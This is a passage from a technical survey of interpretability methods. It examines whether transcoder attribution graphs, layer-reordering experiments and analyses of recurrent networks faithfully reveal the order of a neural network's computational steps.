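The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure to use few features, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table made of first-layer features. One of these, max(0, a − b + c − d − 3), is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the other cases in which the answer is true. Because these features can write directly to the second layer's output, the transcoder's graph runs from the inputs to the answer in one step. A per-layer transcoder, whose first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output, kept both steps. Its second layer could also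 read the original inputs, but it learned to use only e, f, g and h.

The loss favors this shortcut. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a total decoder norm of √4 = 2, while four separate features have norms that add up to 4. Once tanh has levelled off, the single feature incurs about a quarter of the penalty. Olah argues that transcoders cannot depart too far from the network's own steps if they must reproduce its state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder must also match every layer, but it can do so with features it computed much earlier, which weakens this safeguard.

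### Evidence for skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model well enough to run the same test, so the evidence from real models is indirect. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. With the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. With per-layer transcoders, the number of active features was similar across layers.

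On several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the features' contribution to the model's top answer came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders. The two kinds of transcoder came from different groups, so differences in training could explain some of this contrast.

The most detailed example is the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph includes features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another one. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling", with a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had made up. The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model just looks up the memorised phrase.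 The per-layer graph suggested that it combines general grammar with a memorised correction.

The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The successful suppression favours the per-layer account but does not settle the question, because Makelov and colleagues showed that changing activations along a single direction can take effect through a pathway that the network does not use in normal runs.

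One commenter wanted to see the toy network and its transcoder disagree on new inputs, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. The idealised lookup table with four units does disagree with the network on some inputs. If a = b = 1, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the network gives g = 2 and i = 1, while all four units give 0. The researchers welcomed the suggestion but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly but take different steps, one using repeated addition and the other long multiplication.

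Another commenter asked why the number of steps matters if one layer is enough for the task. The researchers answered that a transcoder is supposed to reveal how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps. The commenter also thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the loss makes such omissions systematic, and that they were working on more cases.

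The researchers had proposed a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to. A third comment, which is harder to answer, came from someone who had tried this on Qwen 3, another language model, and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that removing the advantage of writing to several layers may not be enough to restore the missing steps.

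### Mechanisms the transcoder invents

A transcoder can also add a mechanism that the network does not have. Olah demonstrated this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

A transcoder trained only on random inputs found the right solution, with separate features for positive and negative values of each coordinate. Olah then added many copies of one input, p, whose first three coordinates were 1 and the rest 0, to the mostly random training data. Even when p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that responded specifically to p and output p. The features that should have handled the first three coordinates shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

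The network processes p like any other input. The transcoder memorised p because its training penalises active features, and the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three. Memorisation required both this penalty and repeated data, and it depended on the product of the penalty's strength and the amount of repetition.

This error changes the causal graph. In the original network, x₁ affects only y₁. In the transcoder, raising x₁ near p activates the memorised feature more strongly, which raises y₁, y₂ and y₃. An attribution graph would therefore show an influence of x₁ on y₂ that the network lacks, and one joint step where the network performs three independent ones.

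Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, the first three inputs of the real network each affect only their own output, while the transcoder's Jacobian mixes them. Training can penalise the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating whole Jacobians would take too much compute, so the method compares their effects on random vectors. In the toy network, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

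Olah presents the remedy as preliminary and describes two problems with it. A transcoder can match the Jacobian artificially by adding features that are barely active but have large weights, since these change the Jacobian with little penalty. An exact match may also be undesirable in a network with superposition, because the neurons that represent one feature also respond slightly to others, and a good transcoder should leave that interference out.

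The joint review describes a possible case of substituted steps in real models. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show lookup features for combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, but the review warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures into many separate features. The graph may then give the right answer for each sum but misrepresent the model's general procedure.

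### Features that match neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applies Olah's Jacobian comparison to large language models, using 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It reports that many features are close copies of single neurons, with read and write weights similar to the neuron's. These copies are a minority of the features, but in late layers they often account for around half or more of all feature activations.

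The copies are also much more reproducible than the other features. The researchers trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and checked which features reappeared in a second training run. With 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron copies reappeared, but only about 9% of the others did. With a million features, the figures were about 91% and 1%.

Most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's came from the neuron copies too. In late layers, the most active neurons alone matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did. The remaining features could still describe something real, such as a concept spread over many neurons, and Olah did not expect a perfect match. But retraining the transcoder would probably give an analyst a different set of these features, and so a different set of steps.

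Researchers can avoid the problem by tracing neurons directly. The *ADAG* method of Arora and colleagues leaves the model's forward pass unchanged and uses no transcoder, so it needs no error terms to correct for a transcoder's inaccuracies. It works backwards from the output, treating each nonlinearity as multiplication by the factor it applied on that prompt. It also groups neurons automatically by which words activate them and which outputs they promote, although the researcher still chooses the number of groups.

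Tracing neurons still leaves the analyst some choices about how to assign credit. In Llama's MLPs, each neuron multiplies two quantities, and *ADAG* halves the gradient at that point so that each factor gets half the credit. The straight path split the credit for x₁·x₂ the same way, and here too the split is a convention the analyst adopts.

Whether neurons or transcoder features work better depends on the test. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons worse on every measure they used. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the most active neurons and training a small linear correction reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. But attribution graphs made of neurons explained less of the influence on the output than graphs from one leading family of transcoders. The transcoders were also far better at isolating specific two-word phrases. Their chosen feature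 responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did.

Improving a replacement model's predictions can even make it worse at explaining the original model's steps. The joint review describes fine-tuning a transcoder to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The predictions improved, but the share of influence that the replacement model's graphs could trace back to the input fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

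### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they moved it. The graph therefore omits one matching step in the "Aunt Sally" example, and almost everything of interest on other prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that they were crucial. They suspect that these features help the model attend to the right option, but the full mechanism is still a conjecture.

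The perturbation tests cannot detect this fault because they freeze attention in the original model as well. A graph could pass all of them and still omit the step that determines the answer.

Tracing attention is harder because a head computes how much one position attends to another by multiplying a query from the first by a key from the second. If 100 features are active at each position, the attention score is a sum of 10,000 products, one for each pair. Several heads may also perform a function together, so that none of them makes sense alone. The joint review mentions an extension of attribution graphs that accounts for attention, but nobody had reproduced it on open models at that point. The *ADAG* method, from 2026, still does not trace influence through queries and keys.

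Attribution graphs can also omit steps because they show only active features, although a feature's absence can matter. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of a confident answer does not show the suppressed features unless the researcher already suspects that they matter and adds them.

Error terms also break chains, because they send influence forward but have no incoming edges. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all of the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

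### A pairwise test in image models

Later work tested attribution graphs without freezing the original model's attention. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built these graphs for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, using per-layer transcoders. They took the 30 most influential features from each of 86 graphs, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effect on each of the others. They then compared these effects with the influence the graph assigned to each pair.

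The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain image features and 0.55 for graphs that explain text features. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The average was 0.62 in a second version of FLUX.1 and 0.58 in another image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. These averages are somewhat lower than the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found, though the two tests differ in several ways.

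The graphs thus predict which features affect which others much better than chance, even when attention can respond. But the 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, not from a random sample. The comparison also ignores the sign of each effect, so a graph would score just as well if it showed one feature exciting another that it actually suppresses.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is more useful than a simpler way of choosing features. FLUX.1 tends to draw some normally red objects, such as stop signs, in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. The researchers suppressed a feature for red along with three others, which they chose either from the graph or because they tend to be active at the same time as the red one. The requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images with the features from the graph and 76.7% with the co-active features, a difference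 that was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the co-active features. The proposed chain of influence therefore made the intervention more precise, but correlations alone were enough for most of its success.

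## Whether the order of layers matters to the network

The architecture fixes the direction of every arrow between layers in an attribution graph, so the direction is not evidence that the network depends on its layers running in that order. Researchers have tested for this dependence by deleting layers, rearranging them and running them in parallel.

### Many short paths

These experiments began with residual networks for classifying images. Each block in such a network adds its output to its input, as a transformer's layers do. With two blocks, f and g, the output is

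y = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

Skip connections let information bypass any block of a residual network, so two blocks give four possible routes, and each further block doubles the number. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) compared a residual network of 54 blocks with VGG, an older design that has no skip connections and so only one route. Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, and with ten blocks deleted its error rate was still only about 20%. The error also rose gradually as more blocks were shuffled.

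Veit and colleagues concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose combined performance declines slowly as models are removed. They also found that most of the gradient in training the 110-layer residual network came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

However, block g receives x + f(x) as a single input, and unless g is linear, its output does not divide into one part due to x and another due to f(x). Counting paths therefore shows how the blocks are connected, but only experiments can show how far the paths work independently.

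### One estimate, refined many times

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed instead that the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the following blocks improve it. On this account, deleting a block leaves a slightly worse estimate in the same format, which the next block can still use. The ensemble account had not explained how a block can still work when its input comes from a different predecessor.

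Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer network and compared each block's features with their final values. The average difference was close to zero in three of the four groups of blocks, and the spread shrank from block to block. The shrinking is weak evidence for refinement, because a running sum usually gets closer to its total as fewer terms remain.

The two explanations differ about order, because a layer that corrects an earlier estimate depends on that estimate's error, while the members of an ensemble contribute independently. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two explanations apart in language models from how the loss falls as the number of layers, ℓ, grows. If each layer contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the total error is about 1/√ℓ, and the loss, which grows with the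 square of the error, falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead take small steps along a smooth path, each step's error is about 1/ℓ², and the same calculation gives a loss that falls as 1/ℓ³.

About 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging. The changes that neighbouring layers made in Pythia 410M were only weakly related, which doesn't fit a smooth path. But the predicted exponents come from simplified networks without attention, and smooth refinement can also give an exponent near 1 if training is incomplete. Liu and colleagues also allow that layers may form groups that do different jobs in sequence, with averaging only inside each group.

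### Rearranging the layers of language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the token vectors, so without it the later layers receive input unlike their training input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported that only the first layer was crucial when single layers were deleted.

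In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to the middle layers of the 32-layer Llama2-7B. Judged by the median over five benchmarks, running these layers in random order did the least damage, followed by reversing them, then running them side by side and averaging the results, then skipping them. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did the most damage and soon reduced the model to guessing. The middle layers therefore do different things, even though the model tolerates changes in their order.

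Tasks also differed in how much they depended on order. Nearly all the changes reduced performance most on mathematical word problems and science exam questions, and less on commonsense sentence completion. When the layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except the mathematical one. Sun and colleagues see this as consistent with some step-by-step reasoning inside a single forward pass.

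Passing the averaged output through the same parallel layers three times worked better than passing it through once. This could be because the layers depend on one another's results, but it could also be because averaging shrinks each layer's contribution and repeated passes restore it.

In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in performance using perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would make a model as uncertain as it is. Llama 2 7B's perplexity was normally 6.2.

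| Change to the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 side by side | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in side-by-side pairs | 9.1 |

The last change affected 26 layers but kept the 13 pairs in their original order. It raised perplexity about as much as shuffling a much shorter stretch of layers, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers matters less than the order of layers further apart. Perplexity still rose by almost half in each case.

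Reordering the layers harms other networks more. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) used 60 datasets to test models that make predictions from tables of data. Shuffling the layers cut accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them cut it to 0.682.

The order of layers can also be part of the computation if training allows it to vary. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish et al., 2026) introduces a model that chooses the order of its layers for each problem. On sudoku and maze puzzles, the model used different orders for different solution strategies, and controlling the order could make it adopt a particular strategy.

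### What a successful swap can hide

Swapping two layers can leave a model's output unchanged even if one layer was using the other's output. For example, if the layers compute f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x and the input is 1, the output is the same in either order.

| Arrangement | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f, then g | x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) | 6 |
| g, then f | x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) | 6 |
| Side by side | x + f(x) + g(x) | 4 |
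| f deleted | x + g(x) | 3 |

In the normal order, g adds 2 because of the original input and another 2 because of what f added, so a third of the output comes through the chain from f to g. Swapping the layers removes that chain but creates one from g to f that also contributes 2, so the output stays the same even though g used f's result in the original order. A swap tests whether two layers commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. Running the layers side by side reveals the dependence because it cuts the link between them.

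In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) exchanges two layers to test whether they commute, and overwrites one with a copy of the other to test whether the copy can substitute for it. Overwriting changed the output at least as much as exchanging did in every combination of model and layers that Garcia tested. In two Pythia models, the gap between the two tests grew during training, so layers can become harder to substitute for one another without becoming equally sensitive to their order.

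A swap can also seem harmless because of self-repair, because few of the test prompts depend on the chain, or because the researchers check only the top answer, not its lead over the others.

A failed swap is also ambiguous. A layer in a new position receives inputs unlike those it was trained on and may fail for that reason, even if it did not depend on a particular result from the layer it used to follow.

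### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Measuring the effect of one layer on the next gives more direct evidence than measuring accuracy. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and let the rest of the model run. For each later layer l, they calculated

‖Δₗ − Δ̄ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

where Δₗ is what the layer normally adds to the residual stream and Δ̄ₗ is what it adds after the skip. They took the largest change across all tokens and ten mathematical word problems, so that a dependence used only occasionally would still show up.

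Skipping layers in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping layers in the second half changed them much less. Skipping second-half layers also barely affected the processing of later tokens, though those layers were just as important for the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mostly refines next-token probabilities, with each layer working largely independently.

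They also checked whether harder problems use more layers. Their score was the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affected later computation. It did not rise with the difficulty of mathematical problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason, similarly under-use their depth. These results count against the idea that models add a layer of processing for each extra step. They don't show that the steps in the first half are unordered, because a model could go through the same ordered stages on every problem.

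Later work found more variation in how models use their layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used stories that require a model to combine a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and answer with a single token, such as "grandson". In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Models also generally used more layers to combine information from different words as the chains grew longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited, but they found clearer evidence after training models on the task. Csordás and colleagues had averaged over whole answers, which may have hidden such differences.

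A network may also use different amounts of its depth during a long task. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-Thinking as it wrote code over several turns. Dependencies between layers were fairly local in the first turn and spread across almost the full depth in later ones. Later turns also have more text to process, so this need not mean that the reasoning has more steps.

A layer's effect on accuracy doesn't always show whether later layers use it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing middle layers tended to disturb later layers' contributions the most, although models can often lose these layers without much damage to their answers.

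### When the first step comes too late

Questions that combine two facts are some of the best evidence that order matters. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could first identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters on such questions, excluding questions that a model could answer with part of the text missing. They inserted activations into a second prompt that led the model to describe them in words, and recorded the first layer whose activations produced each name.

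When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate name appeared at the word "Imagine" (or its equivalent) by layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt by layer 13.5. When it could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them, these averages rose to 11.9 and 17.2. Biran and colleagues suggest that if the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact needed for the second. However, the intermediate name appeared later on failed questions in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

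The researchers tested their explanation with back-patching. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same word and ran the model from there, so that it could use its early layers again. This produced the right answer on 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

Those figures count a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some successes may be luck. But the successes formed a pattern that fits the explanation. At the end of the prompt in Llama 2 13B, for example, copying from upper layers into lower ones worked best.

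Extra processing can help for other reasons too. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, without retraining, improved its accuracy on questions from six subjects. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also found modest gains from repeating layers. Back-patching may therefore help partly because the extra processing refines the model's answer, not only because it lets the model redo the second step.

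*Back Attention* (2025) adds a trained connection that feeds information from later layers into an early one. Feeding it into layer 6 raised a model's accuracy on a reasoning task from 67.1% to 93.2%, and the benefit declined at higher layers. This decline fits the idea that the model needs enough remaining layers to use the information, though some of the gain may come from the extra training.

The sequence is more complicated for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same decoding method to questions with up to four steps. The table shows the average layer at which each name first appeared on questions the models answered correctly.

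| Model | Steps | First intermediate name, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer appeared before even the first intermediate name. On three-step questions, both models' answers appeared after the first intermediate name but before the second. GPT-J showed no such reversal on four-step questions, but it answered only 42 of them correctly.

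One proposal is that a model can recall a likely answer from the wording of the question before it has worked through the steps. However, decoding a name from an activation does not show that the model uses it. In GPT-J, disrupting early activations at the end of the prompt had a larger effect than disrupting those at the subject, but in Llama 3 8B it had a much smaller effect. Yet the clearest reversal occurred in Llama 3 8B. An early answer may be a guess that the model later confirms or replaces.

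### Where a layer-by-layer story holds

Layer order reflects a real dependence when one part of the network needs a result that another part computes first. Later layers need the first layer's output to process the text correctly, and induction heads need the record that previous-token heads write. Answering two-step factual questions often involves the same kind of dependence. For these questions, an intervention like the one in the Dallas example is stronger evidence of a sequence than the layers at which the two names appear.

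For neighbouring middle layers, and for much of the second half of a model, the layer numbers mostly reflect how the layers are connected rather than an order the computation depends on. A diagram that shows features at layers 20, 21 and 22 as three successive steps needs evidence that each feature uses the previous one's output on that prompt. It is easier to support a claim that an early group of layers identifies the state and a later group identifies its capital, because that claim doesn't depend on the order within either group. Mathematical problems probably depend on layer order more than most tasks do, but a drop in scores after the layers are shuffled doesn't show which steps have to come first.

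## Networks with loops

A feedforward network runs each layer once, so an analyst can number the layers in the order they run. A recurrent network runs the same parts repeatedly, and two parts can affect each other. An analyst who draws such a network as a one-way chain has to cut the loop somewhere, and where they cut it can determine which part looks like the cause.

Two units are enough to show this. Each adds half of the other's value to a constant input of 1:

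x = 1 + 0.5y

y = 1 + 0.5x

The only values that satisfy both equations are x = y = 2.

### Unrolling and cutting

Unrolling rewrites a loop as a chain of copies, one for each time step. For the two units, this gives

xₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.5yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.5xₜ

If both start at 0, they move to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, halving the distance to 2 at each step. Every arrow in the unrolled graph runs from one step to the next, so the graph is acyclic. It is also exact, because it contains the same calculations the network performs. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about feedback in general. The underlying process is causally acyclic over time, but cycles can appear when someone approximates it or describes only its equilibrium.

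Merging the time steps loses the order. The merged graph has an arrow each way between x and y, but it doesn't show that y at step 3 depends on x at step 2. The settled values don't show the order either. If the units update in turn instead of together, x goes to 1, y to 1.5, x to 1.75 and y to 1.875, and they still settle at 2.

Merging can also produce a causal chain that the network lacks. Suppose A feeds B and B feeds C, each with a delay of one step, and the network stops after one step. C has received only B's starting value, so A cannot have affected it, but the merged graph still shows A → B → C.

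Cutting the loop causes a different problem. The table shows the values the network settles to after an analyst removes one edge and replaces it with something else.

| Edge removed | Value put in its place | x | y | Apparent story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 2 | Each drives the other |
| y → x | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | x drives y |
| x → y | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | y drives x |
| y → x | y's settled value, 2 | 2 | 2 | x drives y |

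The equations are symmetric in the two units, so the direction in the second and third rows comes entirely from the cut. The error in the last row is harder to detect, because the one-way diagram reproduces both values exactly even with half of the loop missing. The error appears only when the input changes. If x's constant input rises from 1 to 2, the full loop settles at about x = 3.33 and y = 2.67. The cut version gives x = 3 and y = 2.5, because it leaves out the part of the change that returns to x through y.

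Unrolling was an early way to extend attribution to recurrent networks. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) treated networks as causal models and unrolled the recurrent ones, because a cyclic model can be ambiguous. They then eliminated the hidden states, which left arrows from each step's inputs to the outputs at that step and later ones. These arrows follow the order of time but no longer show what the network passed from one step to the next.

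State-space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent language models in which unrolling gives a particularly simple result. In a basic version, the state h changes with each input u by the rule

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ

Starting from zero, the state after three inputs is b·u₃ + a·b·u₂ + a²·b·u₁. Each term is one input's contribution carried forward through time, so the sum divides the state among the inputs without a separate rule for splitting credit. In Mamba, a and b depend on the current input. The first input's term becomes a₃·a₂·b₁·u₁, whose factors depend on three different tokens. An analyst can credit the whole term to the first token only by holding the other factors fixed, much as circuit tracing freezes attention patterns. The resulting diagram would show that the model retained the first token, but not what caused the retention.

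### Interventions on a settled loop

Researchers sometimes describe only the values a network settles at. In the framework Bongers and colleagues use, a hard intervention on one variable leaves the other equations in place. Setting x to 3 gives y = 2.5, and setting y to 3 gives x = 2.5. Each unit is therefore a cause of the other, and the question of which acts first has no answer at equilibrium.

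The measured effect also depends on how the analyst changes x, and two different results can both be correct because they measure different effects. Forcing x from 2 to 3 raises y by 0.5, because the intervention overrides any feedback to x. Adding 1 to x's constant input raises y by about 0.67, because the change in y feeds back to x and raises y further.

Acyclic equations always have exactly one solution, but cyclic ones may have none or many. The pair x = y and y = x holds for any shared value, while x = y + 1 and y = x holds for none. An intervention can turn a solvable loop into an unsolvable one. A simplified version of an example from Bongers and colleagues has three units:

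a = b + c + 1

b = a

c = −b

Here c cancels b's contribution to a, and the solution is a = b = 1 and c = −1. If an analyst sets c to zero to test what it does, the equations become a = b + 1 and b = a, which no values satisfy. A real network would still produce an output, because it runs for a finite number of steps. But a and b would keep growing, so the measured effect of removing c would depend on when the run stopped.

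Bongers and colleagues define a class of "simple" models that avoid these problems, in which every subset of the equations has exactly one solution for its own variables, given the values of the others. Every intervention on a simple model then has a definite result, and if forcing one variable to a new value changes another, the graph contains a directed path from the first to the second. In other cyclic models, forcing a variable can change another even when no such path exists. A trained network with loops is not guaranteed to be simple, although the two-unit loop is.

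An analyst can also remove a loop by solving it. If p and q are the constant inputs to x and y, the solution is

x = (4p + 2q)/3

y = (2p + 4q)/3

This gives an acyclic graph with arrows from both inputs to both units and none between the units. It predicts the settled values for every choice of inputs, so changing the inputs alone can't expose the missing arrows, but intervening on a unit can. For example, with p = q = 1, the solved version predicts that y stays at 2 when x is forced to 3, but in the loop y rises to 2.5.

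### Checking every connection in a fly vision model

Real recurrent networks are rarely small enough to solve by hand, but *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tests every type of connection in one. The network, flyvis, models how a fruit fly sees motion. Wiring data from real flies determine which of its 64 cell types connect to which, and training on a video task set the remaining 734 parameters. The network has about 1.5 million connections between neurons, but those between the same two cell types share a strength, so there are 604 types of connection.

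Dhawan replaced the current through each class in turn and measured how much the network's estimate of motion changed. Dhawan did this for two behaviours in ten trained versions of the network, which gave 20 sets of true effects, and then compared these effects with the scores from edge attribution patching and integrated gradients.

How connections compare in importance depends on what replaces their currents. Suppose a connection carries a current c, and each unit of current changes the output by g. Removing the current (zero ablation) changes the output by about g·c, while replacing it with another current r changes the output by about g·(c − r). With g = 1, a connection with c = 10 and r = 9 has an effect of 10 under zero ablation and 1 under replacement. Another, with c = 4 and r = 1, has effects of 4 and 3. The two measures rank the connections in opposite orders, although the network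 is the same.

Dhawan mainly replaced a connection's current with a held-out mean, its average on videos showing motion in other directions. The table compares the true effects of that replacement with estimates from two versions of edge attribution patching. One version estimates the effect of zero ablation, and the other adds a term for the replacement current.

| Agreement with the true effects | Score built for zero ablation | Score built for the held-out mean |
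|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, all connections | 0.126 | 0.872 |
| Spearman correlation, strongest connections only | 0.132 | 0.783 |
| AUROC for the true top 20 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| Share of the true top 20 in the score's own top 20 | 49% | 66% |

The mismatched score was almost useless for ranking all 604 connections but still good at finding the most important ones. This is possible because Spearman correlation depends on the order of all the connections. AUROC is the chance that a connection from the true top 20 ranks above one from the other 584, regardless of the order within each group. A ranking that put the right 20 first and shuffled the rest would have an AUROC of 1 but an average Spearman correlation of about 0.1.

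On average, about six connections were also in the top 20 under each of zero, held-out-mean and counterfactual replacement, where chance would give almost none. A connection that carries a large current to a place where changes strongly affect the output will probably score highly under any of them. But the correlation among the strongest connections was low, so the mismatch affected more than the order of negligible ones.

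Matching helped integrated gradients less, raising its correlations with the true effects from 0.122 to 0.565 on one behaviour and from 0.007 to 0.385 on the other. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the method weakens all 604 connections together, while the true effects come from replacing one connection at a time.

Even a perfect set of these scores wouldn't show the order in which the connections had their effects. Each true effect comes from replacing a connection throughout the stimulus, which merges the time steps. Dhawan classifies 97.7% of the connections as recurrent. If the connections from A to B and from B to A both score highly, the scores don't show which influence came first or how many times the influence went around the loop.

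The scores also do not identify a circuit that works alone. Dhawan tested whether a subset of connections could reproduce the network's output on at least six of eight video clips, with everything else ablated to zero. A greedy search, which adds whichever connection helps most, found no such subset of 60 or fewer connections in any of the ten networks. Adding connections in order of their true individual effects took a median of 320 connections to reach that threshold.

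The search seemed far more successful when Dhawan replaced each ablated current with its average on the same clip. It found working subsets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of the 16 contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that reads out motion. In the other 13, information from the video could not have travelled through the supposed circuit. The answer came from the replacement currents, which differ from clip to clip and so carry information about the stimulus. The same thing happens in the two-unit loop when an analyst cuts the edge from y to x and puts y's settled value in its place.

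We also can't tell from the wiring alone which parts a trained network relies on. Dhawan silenced the T4 and T5 cells, which detect the direction of motion in real flies, in all 50 available versions of flyvis. Forty versions then reproduced their normal output on at most two of the eight clips, but two versions still passed the six-clip test. Silencing also removed eight of the 34 cell types that feed the readout, so the damage in the 40 may partly come from the readout's missing inputs. The variation between versions is still a reason not to generalise from the causal order in one of them.

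### A plan that grows from both ends

Research on the puzzle game Sokoban describes a loop in more detail. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid of walls and can't pull them, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a recurrent network trained on the game holds a plan that predicts its actions about 50 moves ahead. The plan gets longer and better over the first few moves.

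*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same network, explains much of how it builds the plan. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Parts of its state act as maps of the board, one or more for each direction. High activation on a square means a box there will later move in that map's direction.

Activation first appears next to the boxes and the targets. Learned connections then extend it square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path and erases it. Where two routes conflict, the maps inhibit each other until one route remains.

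The network therefore doesn't work out the moves in the order they appear in the plan. A diagram that ran from the first push to the last would describe the plan correctly, but it would show a sequence that the computation doesn't follow, since the network starts at both ends. It would also leave out the loop through which a dead end late in a path can erase the moves that lead to it.

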